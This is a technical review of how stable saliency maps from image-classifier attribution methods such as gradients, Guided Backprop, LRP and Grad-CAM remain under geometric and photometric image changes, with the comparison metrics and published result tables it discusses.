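# Stability of saliency maps under rotation, translation, scaling and colour changes: gradients, Guided Backprop and LRP

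## Saliency maps and what should happen to them when an image changes

A saliency map is an image-sized array that scores each pixel's contribution to an image classifier's output. An attribution method computes such a map for a trained network, and it is post-hoc if it leaves the network unchanged. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image, to see which parts led to the predicted class. Developers use these maps to debug classifiers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a medical use in which a network predicts a disease from a scan and the map shows the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction.

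Researchers have proposed many attribution methods since 2013, and their maps often differ. One way to test a method is to tilt or dim a photograph, check that the predicted class stays the same, and compare the new map with the original. Stability is how closely the new map matches the one that should result from the change.

### What the classifier computes

An image classifier turns an array of numbers into a probability for each class on a fixed list. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, green and blue value at each pixel, which makes just over 150,000 numbers. Most stability tests have used convolutional networks, which pass these numbers through a stack of layers built from a few simple operations.

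Convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the array. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the value under it and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero. Max-pooling slides a window over the feature map and keeps only the largest value in each window. The stride is the step, in pixels, between neighbouring positions of a filter or pooling window. A stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the feature map. In a dense layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer does not use the grid layout of the image.

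*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a typical network of this kind. Its first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels at stride 2, then a ReLU, then max-pooling over 3 by 3 windows, also at stride 2. This produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 values. The fifth layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, and dense layers turn these 9,216 numbers into one number per class.

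That last number is the class score. A final step, the softmax, converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Many attribution methods start from the score and leave out the softmax, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

### From the class score to a map

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value alone changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this gradient to make saliency maps. The paper starts from a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is S(I) = w·I + b, so the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients at that image.

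Computing a gradient saliency map takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs from the pixels to the class score, and the backward pass runs from the score back to the pixels, using the chain rule at each layer. At a convolution, the backward pass applies the same filters, flipped. At a max-pooling window, it sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU, it keeps the gradient if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass and sets it to zero otherwise. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, four ReLU units have inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the 0.4 gets through. Even the largest gradient, 1.1, becomes zero because its unit's input was 0.

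At the input layer, each pixel has three gradients, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's saliency, which gave them a complete map from a single backward pass.

A backward rule is the way a method passes scores from a layer's outputs to its inputs. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, runs the layers in reverse and lets only positive values pass back through a ReLU, whatever the unit's input was in the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which passes a value back only if it is positive and the unit was active in the forward pass. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes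 the class score backward layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until each pixel has a positive amount (evidence for the class) or a negative one (evidence against it). An LRP composite uses different backward rules in different layers.

Other methods compute the ordinary gradient and then process it further. Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this product approximates the change in the output if the input went to zero. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) averages the gradients along a straight path from a neutral image, often a black one, to the actual photograph, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, weights each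 feature map there by its average gradient, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The result is coarse. In the VGG networks, the map has 14 by 14 cells before enlargement, one for every 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image.

### Invariance and equivariance

Darkening a photograph of a bird should not change its saliency map if the classifier still predicts the same species. If the highest scores were on the head, they should stay there, because the head has not moved. This is called invariance, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes. If the original photograph is rotated by 15 degrees and the predicted species is again unchanged, the high scores should move with the head, so the new map should be the old one rotated by 15 degrees. This is called equivariance, which means that the output undergoes the same change as the input.

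If x is the image, g the change and e(x) the saliency map, invariance means e(g(x)) = e(x) and equivariance means e(g(x)) = g(e(x)). Photometric changes (brightness, contrast, hue, saturation) leave the content of the image in place, so the map should be invariant to them. Geometric changes (rotation, translation, scaling, flips) move the content, so the map should be equivariant. Comparing the bird's two maps pixel by pixel after the rotation therefore requires realignment, which means rotating one map to match the other.

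Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, give these definitions a general form. If a cat moves one pixel to the right, the probability of "cat" should not change, but the saliency map, like an outline of the cat, should move one pixel to the right. Likewise, if a heartbeat recording shifts in time, the stretch that the map marks as important should shift by the same amount. For classifiers whose output is exactly the same before and after the change, they argue that a map that fails to follow the image is a fault of the attribution method.

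Ordinary classifiers seldom keep the same computation when an image is transformed, even if the predicted class stays the same. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that after a flip or a rotation a model may rely on a different region, even an irrelevant one, and still predict the same class. Suppose the class score for an upright bird depends mostly on its head, and the score for the rotated bird depends mostly on the branch it sits on. A faithful map, whose high values mark pixels that really affect the output, should then highlight the head in the first image and the branch in the second. A map that simply rotated with the bird would be wrong. Equivariance is therefore a fair requirement only to the extent that the model uses corresponding parts of the two images. Jiao and colleagues also note that agreement between two maps doesn't prove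 that the model does this, since the maps may describe the model poorly.

### Everyday changes and crafted noise

These changes occur without an attacker, because people hold cameras at an angle, stand nearer or further away, and take pictures in poor light. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, consider failures under such changes more worrying than failures under attack, because the changes are everywhere and occur naturally. Deliberately crafted pixel noise is a separate problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for nearly invisible perturbations that drastically alter the map without changing the predicted label.

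The harm to a user can be much the same whether the change in the map comes from the network or from the attribution method. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician with a pathology image that a network has labelled malignant. The map highlights one section of the tissue, and the clinician may choose a biopsy site accordingly. Suppose the same slide is scanned again a few degrees askew, and the network still labels it malignant but the map highlights another section. The network may have used different tissue the second time, in which case the basis for the diagnosis is less solid than it seemed, or it may have used the same tissue and only the attribution method gave a different answer. The clinician cannot tell which from the two maps alone.

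Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because nobody has a correct map to check them against. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of altering the image, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

### What can make a map change

When the bird's two maps differ, the cause may be the image operation, the network, the backward rule or the score used to compare the maps.

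The image operation is seldom as simple as g in the formulas. A horizontal flip only reorders the pixels, but a rotation by 15 degrees puts most pixels between grid positions, so software has to compute new values from their neighbours. The rotation also pushes the corners of the photograph out of the frame and leaves empty corners to fill. Tětková and Hansen filled them with black and compared the maps only where both images had content; other fillings made a negligible difference in their preliminary experiments. Strong darkening can also lose information, because pixels that reach zero cannot get any darker.

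The network's own output may also change when the image does. Zeiler and Fergus tested five images and found the output stable under translation and scaling but generally not under rotation. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found less stability under translation and scaling. They gave six pretrained networks 1,000 images each and shifted or resized every image by a single pixel. In the least stable set-ups, the top class changed for close to 30 percent of the images, even though they applied the same change to every image and didn't search for a harmful one. The figure depends heavily on the set-up. When they shifted an ordinary crop of the photograph, it was 6 or 14 percent for ResNet50, depending on which software package supplied the trained network. When they shifted a shrunken copy on a black background,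 it was 20 or 29 percent.

Azulay and Weiss trace much of this to stride. A filter might respond only when a bird's eye is exactly at its centre. At stride 1, the response moves with the eye. At stride 2, the filter skips every other position, so it responds only when the eye is on an even pixel. Strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2 the combined step is 60 pixels, so one can expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Rotation remains difficult for recent networks. All the models in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) lost accuracy steadily as the angle grew from 0 to 20 degrees, and a modification that made them much more robust to translation brought no significant gain against rotation or scaling.

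A network's output can stay nearly constant when an image is transformed even if its gradient does not transform with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed one network through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant under rotations and reflections while the equivariance of its gradient broke down. Tětková and Hansen compared saliency methods on the same network and the same altered photographs, and some methods' maps were far more stable than others. Since the network and photographs were the same, the difference must come from the backward rule or from what a method does with the gradients afterwards.

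The comparison score matters because maps differ in texture. If a map's high and low values alternate pixel by pixel like the squares of a chessboard, it looks the same after a one-pixel shift, but its pixel-by-pixel correlation with the original is −1, the lowest possible value. The same shift would barely lower the correlation for a map with one broad, smooth patch. A low correlation after a small rotation can therefore mean that the high scores have moved to another part of the bird, or only that a fine-grained pattern has shifted by a pixel.

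## How stability is measured

Studies test stability in much the same way but differ more in the scores they use for comparison. The choice of score can determine whether a method looks stable.

### The test, step by step

Tětková and Hansen took 500 random photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and analysed those that the network classified correctly. Suppose one is the bird photograph. Software rotates it by 15 degrees and fills the empty corners with black. The network processes both versions, and the attribution method computes a map for each. The software then rotates the original photograph's map by 15 degrees so that the two maps align. A mask removes every pixel whose content is missing from either version, and a comparison score reduces the remaining pixels to one number. Photometric changes need neither realignment nor a mask.

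They repeated the test at evenly spaced magnitudes. For each kind of change, they chose a range wide enough for the average probability of the correct class to drop by at least 10 percent at one end. For ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, this gave rotations of up to 18 degrees either way, scaling by factors from 0.89 to 1.11, and shifts of up to 6 percent. Matching the ranges makes a rotation test about as hard for the network as a brightness test, but the ranges then depend on the network. At 18 degrees of rotation, the mask removes about 12 percent of the frame.

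Other studies vary these steps. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) leaves the original map unchanged and rotates the map of the rotated image back. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) takes a random crop of 75 to 90 percent of the image, enlarges it to full size, and applies the same crop and enlargement to the original map. The enlarged crop has no empty corners and so needs no padding, but this method covers only zooms and shifts.

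The studies also differ in what they do when a change to the image affects the prediction. Tětková and Hansen keep these cases and allow for the drop in probability afterwards. Daroya and colleagues score them separately. If the predicted class stays the same, agreement between the maps counts towards a "consistency" score (c). If the class changes, they expect the map to change too, and disagreement counts towards a "sensitivity" score (s). Their final measure is the harmonic mean of the two, 2sc/(s + c). A map that never changed would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, giving a final score of 0. It is debatable whether a new prediction always calls for a new map, because a network that labels a flamingo correctly and then, after a small change, labels it an ibis may have used the legs and bill both times.

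The standard measure in tests with pixel noise is max-sensitivity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as the largest distance between the map of an image x and the map of any image y within a radius r of x. This is a worst case, whereas the rotation test averages over a range of angles. A rotated photograph differs from the original at almost every pixel, so it lies far outside any small radius, and a low max-sensitivity is weak evidence of stability under rotation.

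### Scores for comparing two maps

Let a and b be the two realigned maps, each a list of n pixel scores with means ā and b̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

The Pearson correlation between two maps is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the negative of the other. Doubling every value in one map does not change it. This helps when comparing attribution methods, which produce values on very different scales, but it also means that a map can fade evenly without lowering the correlation. A few extreme pixels can dominate the result. If two unrelated maps of 10,000 pixels each have a standard deviation of 1, setting the same single pixel to 100 in both raises their correlation from about 0 to about 0.5.

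Cosine similarity, Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖‖b‖), is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. Crabbé and van der Schaar average it over a set of transformations to get their equivariance score. If maps have no negative values, their cosine similarity can be high even when they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.

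The top-1000 intersection is the share of the 1,000 highest-valued pixels that two maps have in common. It uses only these pixels because people mostly notice the brightest parts of a heatmap. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, they make up about 2 percent of the total, so two random maps score about 0.02. The remaining pixels don't affect the score, and a pixel that drops from rank 1,000 to rank 1,001 lowers it as much as one that drops to last place.

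Top-pixel overlap counts a high score that moves to the next pixel as a mismatch. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, added random noise to ImageNet photographs and found an average overlap of 0.38 for the gradient maps of a ResNet50. When they counted a pixel as matched if it lay in a 7 by 7 window around any top pixel of the other map, the overlap rose to 0.79. Small displacements explain some of the apparent instability, but the tolerance also makes chance matches far more likely. Windows of that size around 1,000 randomly scattered pixels cover about 62 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would score about 0.62.

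Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. Ranking stops extreme values from dominating, but it also gives a background pixel as much weight as one on the bird, so tens of thousands of tiny background values can determine the result. The two correlations can differ noticeably on the same maps. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared maps before and after randomising a network's final layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation.

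Shared zeros push Spearman correlation towards 1. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) took two lists of 784 random positive numbers and set the same entries to zero in both. With half the entries at zero, the correlation was already above 0.8. This is one reason to mask the corners after a rotation. Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, and the realigned original map would normally have zeros in the same corners.

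Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how good a distorted picture looks to people. It compares the means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₐᵦ of the two maps, usually patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)).

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM because of its link to human perception, and they found similar results with Pearson correlation.

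The constants matter when a map is nearly flat. For unrelated patches, the covariance is zero and the variance part of the formula reduces to C₂ / (σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂). Daroya and colleagues give C₂ as 0.03 for maps with values between 0 and 1. If both patches have a variance of 0.003, this part is 0.83 even though the patches are unrelated.

Noisy maps, by contrast, get a low stability score even if their high values stay on the same part of the bird, because noise lowers SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM as long as the covariance is not negative. They were studying a test that randomises a network's weights and favours methods whose maps change, so a method can do well in that test simply by being noisy.

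### Signed or absolute values

Many saliency maps contain negative values, and researchers can compare maps with or without the signs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which introduced the weight-randomisation test, reports Spearman correlation both ways. Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute values and divide each by their sum.

The choice between absolute and signed scores can reverse a result. Sundararajan and Taly used small images of handwritten digits to compare integrated-gradients maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after randomising its weights. With absolute values, the Spearman correlation stayed close to 1. It fell to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, which score zero in both maps, and to 0 when they instead kept the signs.

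The remaining 0.4 comes from the image itself. Integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so both maps contain the same digit as a factor. The same can happen in a stability test. After realignment, two maps from integrated gradients or input times gradient contain roughly the same pixel values as a factor, so their absolute values can correlate even if the gradients are unrelated.

In LRP, a negative score is evidence against the class. In a plain gradient map, the sign shows only whether raising the pixel's value would raise or lower the class score, and Simonyan and colleagues dropped it. Each pixel in a colour image also has three scores, which can be combined in different ways. If they are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, their mean is 0 and their largest value is 0.5. A poster by Tětková on images of grain lists the way of combining them among the many choices that strongly affect a map.

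### Fine detail and interpolation

Pixel-by-pixel scores are biased towards coarse maps. Shifting a chessboard pattern of +1 and −1 by one pixel makes every product aᵢbᵢ equal to −1. Because the pattern has a mean of zero, its Pearson correlation with the shifted copy is also −1. Taking absolute values first would make every pixel 1 in both maps, giving a cosine similarity of 1.

For a single bell-shaped blob of width s (its standard deviation, in pixels) on a large empty background, a copy that is d pixels out of place has a correlation of about exp(−d²/4s²) with the original. An error of one pixel lowers the correlation to 0.999 when s = 20 pixels and to 0.78 when s = 1 pixel. If every pixel has an independent random value, the same error lowers it to about 0.

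Realignment itself introduces errors of this kind, because rotating a map usually involves interpolation. Bilinear interpolation fills each new pixel with a weighted average of its four nearest neighbours. If the new pixels fall halfway between the squares of a chessboard pattern, each one averages two values of +1 and two of −1, and the pattern disappears. If a map of independent random values is shifted half a pixel to the right and half a pixel down, and then back again, the result correlates with the original at only about 0.67. This loss comes entirely from interpolation, since no network is involved. The same shifts would hardly change the broad blob.

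Researchers can measure the effect of interpolation by rotating a map forwards and back and comparing it with the original. They can also avoid interpolation by using flips, quarter turns or shifts by whole pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar define their scores for exact, reversible transformations like these. In their translation example, values that leave one end of the signal re-enter at the other, so no padding is needed. For rotations by other angles, a mask can exclude the black corners from the comparison, but the corners are still part of the network's input and can change the rest of the map. Tětková and Hansen, however, found little difference between ways of filling the corners.

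Coarseness matters most when a comparison includes coarse methods like Grad-CAM. Raatikainen and Rahtu measured Spearman correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 on a ResNet50 for Grad-CAM and three of its variants, compared with 0.47 for Guided Backprop, which scores every pixel separately. Some of this gap may come from the difference in resolution.

Smoothing all maps to the same resolution first would make the comparison fairer. Kamath and colleagues similarly average each map over small windows before computing rank correlations, and they prove that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. But smoothing can also hide real changes. If the high scores move a few pixels, from the bird's eye to the base of its bill, the smoothed map may look much the same.

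### The S score

A comparison score describes one photograph at one magnitude of change. Tětková and Hansen combine the scores from all magnitudes and relate them to the stability of the prediction. They first plot the score against the magnitude, which gives a response curve, and plot the probability of the correct class as a second curve.

Both curves must equal 1 for the unchanged image. The correlation curve already does, because a map correlates perfectly with itself. The probability curve usually starts lower, so it is shifted upwards. If the network gives the unchanged image of a bird a probability of 0.8, the shift adds 0.2 at every point, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 becomes a drop from 1 to 0.9. For an image that starts at 0.3, a drop to 0.2 also becomes a drop from 1 to 0.9, although the probability has fallen by a third.

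The next step is the area under each curve as a share of the largest possible area. For a curve c(x) over magnitudes from M to N, this is

A = (1 / (N − M)) ∫ c(x) dx, with x running from M to N.

S is the area for the map divided by the area for the probability. Suppose the correlation falls in a straight line from 1 for the upright bird to 0.2 at 18 degrees in either direction. The area for the map is then (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60. If the shifted probability falls from 1 to 0.9, the area for the probability is 0.95, and S is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The same calculation works with the top-1000 intersection in place of the correlation.

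S is above 1 when the map's curve has a larger area than the probability curve. If the correlation in the example fell only to 0.96, the map's area would be 0.98 and S would be 1.03, even though the map had changed slightly. A map that did not change would get 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The highest possible S therefore depends on how stable the network's predictions are.

The division also hides how much the map itself changed. A map area of 0.60 and a prediction area of 0.95 give an S of 0.63, but so do areas of 0.50 and 0.79, where both the map and the prediction are less stable. This doesn't matter when comparing methods on the same photograph, network and kind of change, because every method's area is divided by the same number. It can matter when comparing networks, or rotation with brightness. Averaging over magnitudes also hides how early the correlation falls. A correlation that drops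 to 0.6 at the slightest tilt and stays there has almost the same area as one that declines steadily to 0.2, but only the first would be a problem for a camera that is two degrees off level.

Probability is also an imperfect measure of how much the network's computation has changed. With two classes, a rotation could halve a class's lead in score from 10 to 5 and lower its probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A map that correctly reflected this change would get a low S. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that a robustness measure should separate the faults of the attribution method from those of the network. Dividing by the probability area only partly separates them, because a network can give the same probability while relying on the bird's head in one image and the branch in the other.

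## Which methods kept their maps in direct comparisons

Tětková and Hansen's comparison of eight methods, released in April 2023, provides the most direct evidence on gradients, Guided Backprop and LRP. Maps from Guided Backprop and one LRP composite were nearly as stable as the network's predictions, while maps from plain gradients were far less stable. Studies from August 2022 and September 2023 favour Grad-CAM and its variants instead, but they tested a different set of methods and used different scores.

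### Eight methods on one network

The main ResNet50 classified 391 of the 500 photographs correctly, and the scores are averages over those 391. Tětková and Hansen scaled and shifted the photographs, rotated them by up to 18 degrees, and added or subtracted up to 95 units of brightness, 30 of hue and 70 of saturation, in the units of the ImgAug software. They set these ranges using the same 10 percent drop in probability.

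Three of the eight methods are LRP composites. Their names list the backward rules for the dense layers, the convolutional layers and the first layer, in that order. All three use the epsilon rule in the dense layers and differ most in the convolutional layers, where EpsilonPlusFlat passes scores back only through positive contributions. EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat also uses negative contributions, but counts them half as much as positive ones. EpsilonGammaBox uses both and increases positive weights by a quarter.

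The table shows the S scores, where 1 means the map was as stable as the prediction. The standard errors are at most 0.007.

| Method | Rotation | Scaling | Translation | Brightness | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 |
| Input times gradient | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 |
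| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 |

Most maps were less stable than the predictions. Only six of the 48 scores are above 1, and all six are for photometric changes.

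Gradients and input times gradient did worst. The predicted probability changed little under rotation, so an S of 0.127 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.12. That average includes the upright image, where the correlation is 1 by definition. A correlation that fell in a straight line from 1 and then stayed at zero would have to reach zero at about 4 degrees to give this average. Guided Backprop's score of 0.819 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 over the same angles.

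Realignment may explain some of the gap, since interpolation does more damage to finely textured maps. It cannot explain all of it, because gradients scored only 0.35 to 0.47 on photometric changes, which need no realignment. Integrated gradients scored higher than plain gradients on all six changes, but its best score on a geometric change was only 0.327.

The three LRP composites differ widely in stability. Under rotation, EpsilonPlusFlat scored 0.796, while EpsilonGammaBox scored 0.480, only slightly above deconvolution's 0.434. Under brightness changes, two of the three composites scored about 0.65, far below deconvolution. In their summary, Tětková and Hansen name LRP composites and Guided Backprop as the most stable methods, but this description fits EpsilonPlusFlat much better than EpsilonGammaBox.

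Deconvolution was stable only under photometric changes. It averaged 0.99 over brightness, hue and saturation, almost the same as Guided Backprop's 1.01. Over the three geometric changes, it averaged 0.44, compared with 0.85 for Guided Backprop.

The standard errors cover variation between photographs but not variation from retraining the network. Tětková and Hansen also tested two other convolutional networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2 small. They report similar tendencies but give the table of scores only for ResNet50.

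Tětková and Hansen conclude that explanations cannot justify giving neural networks important tasks without more stable methods. The scores for gradients support that concern, but Guided Backprop and EpsilonPlusFlat are much more stable, at least over these ranges.

### Training with more augmentation

Developers usually train classifiers on randomly altered copies of the training images, a practice called data augmentation. This tends to make predictions more stable and could do the same for saliency maps. Tětková and Hansen therefore trained each of their three architectures from scratch twice, once with a full recipe and once with a limited recipe that left out TrivialAugment. TrivialAugment applies one random change of random strength to each training image, such as a rotation or a change of brightness.

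The two ResNet50 networks reached almost the same accuracy, 80.28 and 79.89 percent, and their S scores for brightness also differed very little. Tětková and Hansen conclude that training with augmentation does not reduce the instability of the maps.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The limited recipe still used horizontal flips and random resized crops. These crops shift and rescale the image content, so both networks had trained on two of the three geometric changes in the test. The limited recipe for ResNet50 also kept random erasing, which blanks out part of an image, and two techniques that mix pairs of images. No network trained only on unaltered photographs, so the result shows only that adding TrivialAugment to a recipe with plenty of augmentation made little difference.

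Tětková and Hansen acknowledge that crops resemble translation and scaling, but they see no difference between the results for these two changes and the rest. This is only weak evidence that crops have no effect, because the kinds of change differ in range and difficulty. S could also miss a benefit, because it would stay the same if the additional augmentation made the maps and the predictions more stable in the same proportion.

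Training that targets the maps directly has had a larger effect. In July 2026, Jiao and colleagues reported results for two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them through attention. They measured the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after a horizontal flip, with a penalty for very large regions. The score was only 0.14 for ViT-B/16 and 0.15 for the larger ViT-L/16.

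Jiao and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to rely on corresponding regions in the original and transformed images. The overlap rose to 0.27 and 0.23, and accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points. Two older training schemes, which align gradient-based maps, left the overlap between 0.13 and 0.15. Some of the gain is expected because the new training optimises for much the same agreement that the test measures.

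### A repeat on barley grains

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (preprint June 2024, journal version 9 October 2025), Tětková, Dreier and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of barley. They trained one small convolutional network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection that leaves pink markings, and another to detect skinned grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks were about 96 percent accurate.

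The 10 percent rule gave very different ranges for the two defects, with rotations of up to 40 degrees for pink fusarium but only 8 degrees for skinned grains. The table compares Tětková and colleagues' S scores under rotation with the earlier ones for ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet, up to 18° | Pink fusarium, up to 40° | Skinned, up to 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.127 | 0.364 | 0.317 |
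| Input times gradient | 0.126 | 0.408 | 0.405 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.444 | 0.448 |
| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.420 | 0.333 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.819 | 0.630 | 0.485 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.704 | 0.718 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.583 | 0.587 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.550 | 0.471 |

Tětková and colleagues describe the results as very similar to those on ImageNet and suggest that stability does not depend heavily on the data. The order of the methods partly supports this, since EpsilonPlusFlat is at or near the top in all three columns and gradients are at or near the bottom. But Guided Backprop's lead over gradients varies, from 0.69 on ImageNet to 0.27 on pink fusarium and 0.17 on skinned grains. The images, the network and the ranges all changed between the studies, so the cause is unclear.

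The methods ranked differently under photometric changes. For hue changes on the pink fusarium images, gradients scored 1.002 and EpsilonPlusFlat scored 0.912. This was a mild test, because the hue range was only 5 units, compared with 30 on ImageNet. Deconvolution again did well on photometric changes (1.03 to 1.13) and poorly on rotation.

Tětková and colleagues also measured how much the maps changed when they slightly perturbed the pixels. On pink fusarium, the average sensitivity was 12.2 for Guided Backprop, 4.2 for gradients and 1.4 for EpsilonPlusFlat, where lower values mean more stable maps. Guided Backprop was more stable than gradients under rotation but less stable under small perturbations. The three methods had the same order of sensitivity on skinned grains.

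The preprint's tables also include LIME and SHAP, which score whole segments of an image. Every S score the tables give for these two methods matches the score for gradients to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

### Studies that favour Grad-CAM

In August 2022, Raatikainen and Rahtu compared Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM and three of its variants. They used two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and retrained the last layer of each on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The table gives the average Spearman correlation in their crop test, which enlarges a random part of the image to full size.

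| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.669 | 0.593 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.908 | 0.886 | 0.634 | 0.459 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.878 | 0.777 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.132 | 0.107 |

Guided Backprop came last on both convolutional networks in Raatikainen and Rahtu's test, although it was among the best methods in Tětková and Hansen's. The results are compatible because the tests differed. Raatikainen and Rahtu did not include plain gradients or LRP, so all the methods they compared with Guided Backprop had the advantage of coarse maps. They also used Spearman instead of Pearson correlation. Their crops enlarged the content by about 5 to 15 percent and usually shifted it as well, whereas Tětková and Hansen scaled by at most 11 percent and tested shifts separately.

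A second test shows how much a map's resolution can affect its score. Raatikainen and Rahtu turned still photographs into short videos that zoom in by a factor of 1.5 over 75 frames and then zoom out. They compared the maps of consecutive frames without realigning them. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM both scored 0.987, while Guided Backprop scored 0.592. Consecutive frames differ in scale by less than 1 percent, so most content moves by about a pixel or less in a 224-pixel frame. Such a small shift barely changes a coarse map but can considerably lower the score of a pixel-level map.

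The COSE study by Daroya and colleagues, from September 2023, tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, two variants of integrated gradients (BlurIG and Guided IG), SmoothGrad and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. The study did not test Guided Backprop or LRP. It used supervised and self-supervised versions of two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) on five datasets, for a total of 40 settings. The datasets ranged from small pictures of everyday objects to satellite images and photos of 200 bird species.

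The changes included translation, rotation, flips, blur, contrast, brightness and colour, and the networks had seen all of these in training. Grad-CAM had the highest combined score overall:

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33% |
| LIME | 60.11% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% |

Grad-CAM was best in 65 percent of the settings and BlurIG in 22.5 percent. These percentages do not measure stability alone, because the combined score is also higher when maps change with the prediction. Daroya and colleagues count changes to the network here as well as to the image, comparing the maps of the finished network with those from earlier stages of its training.

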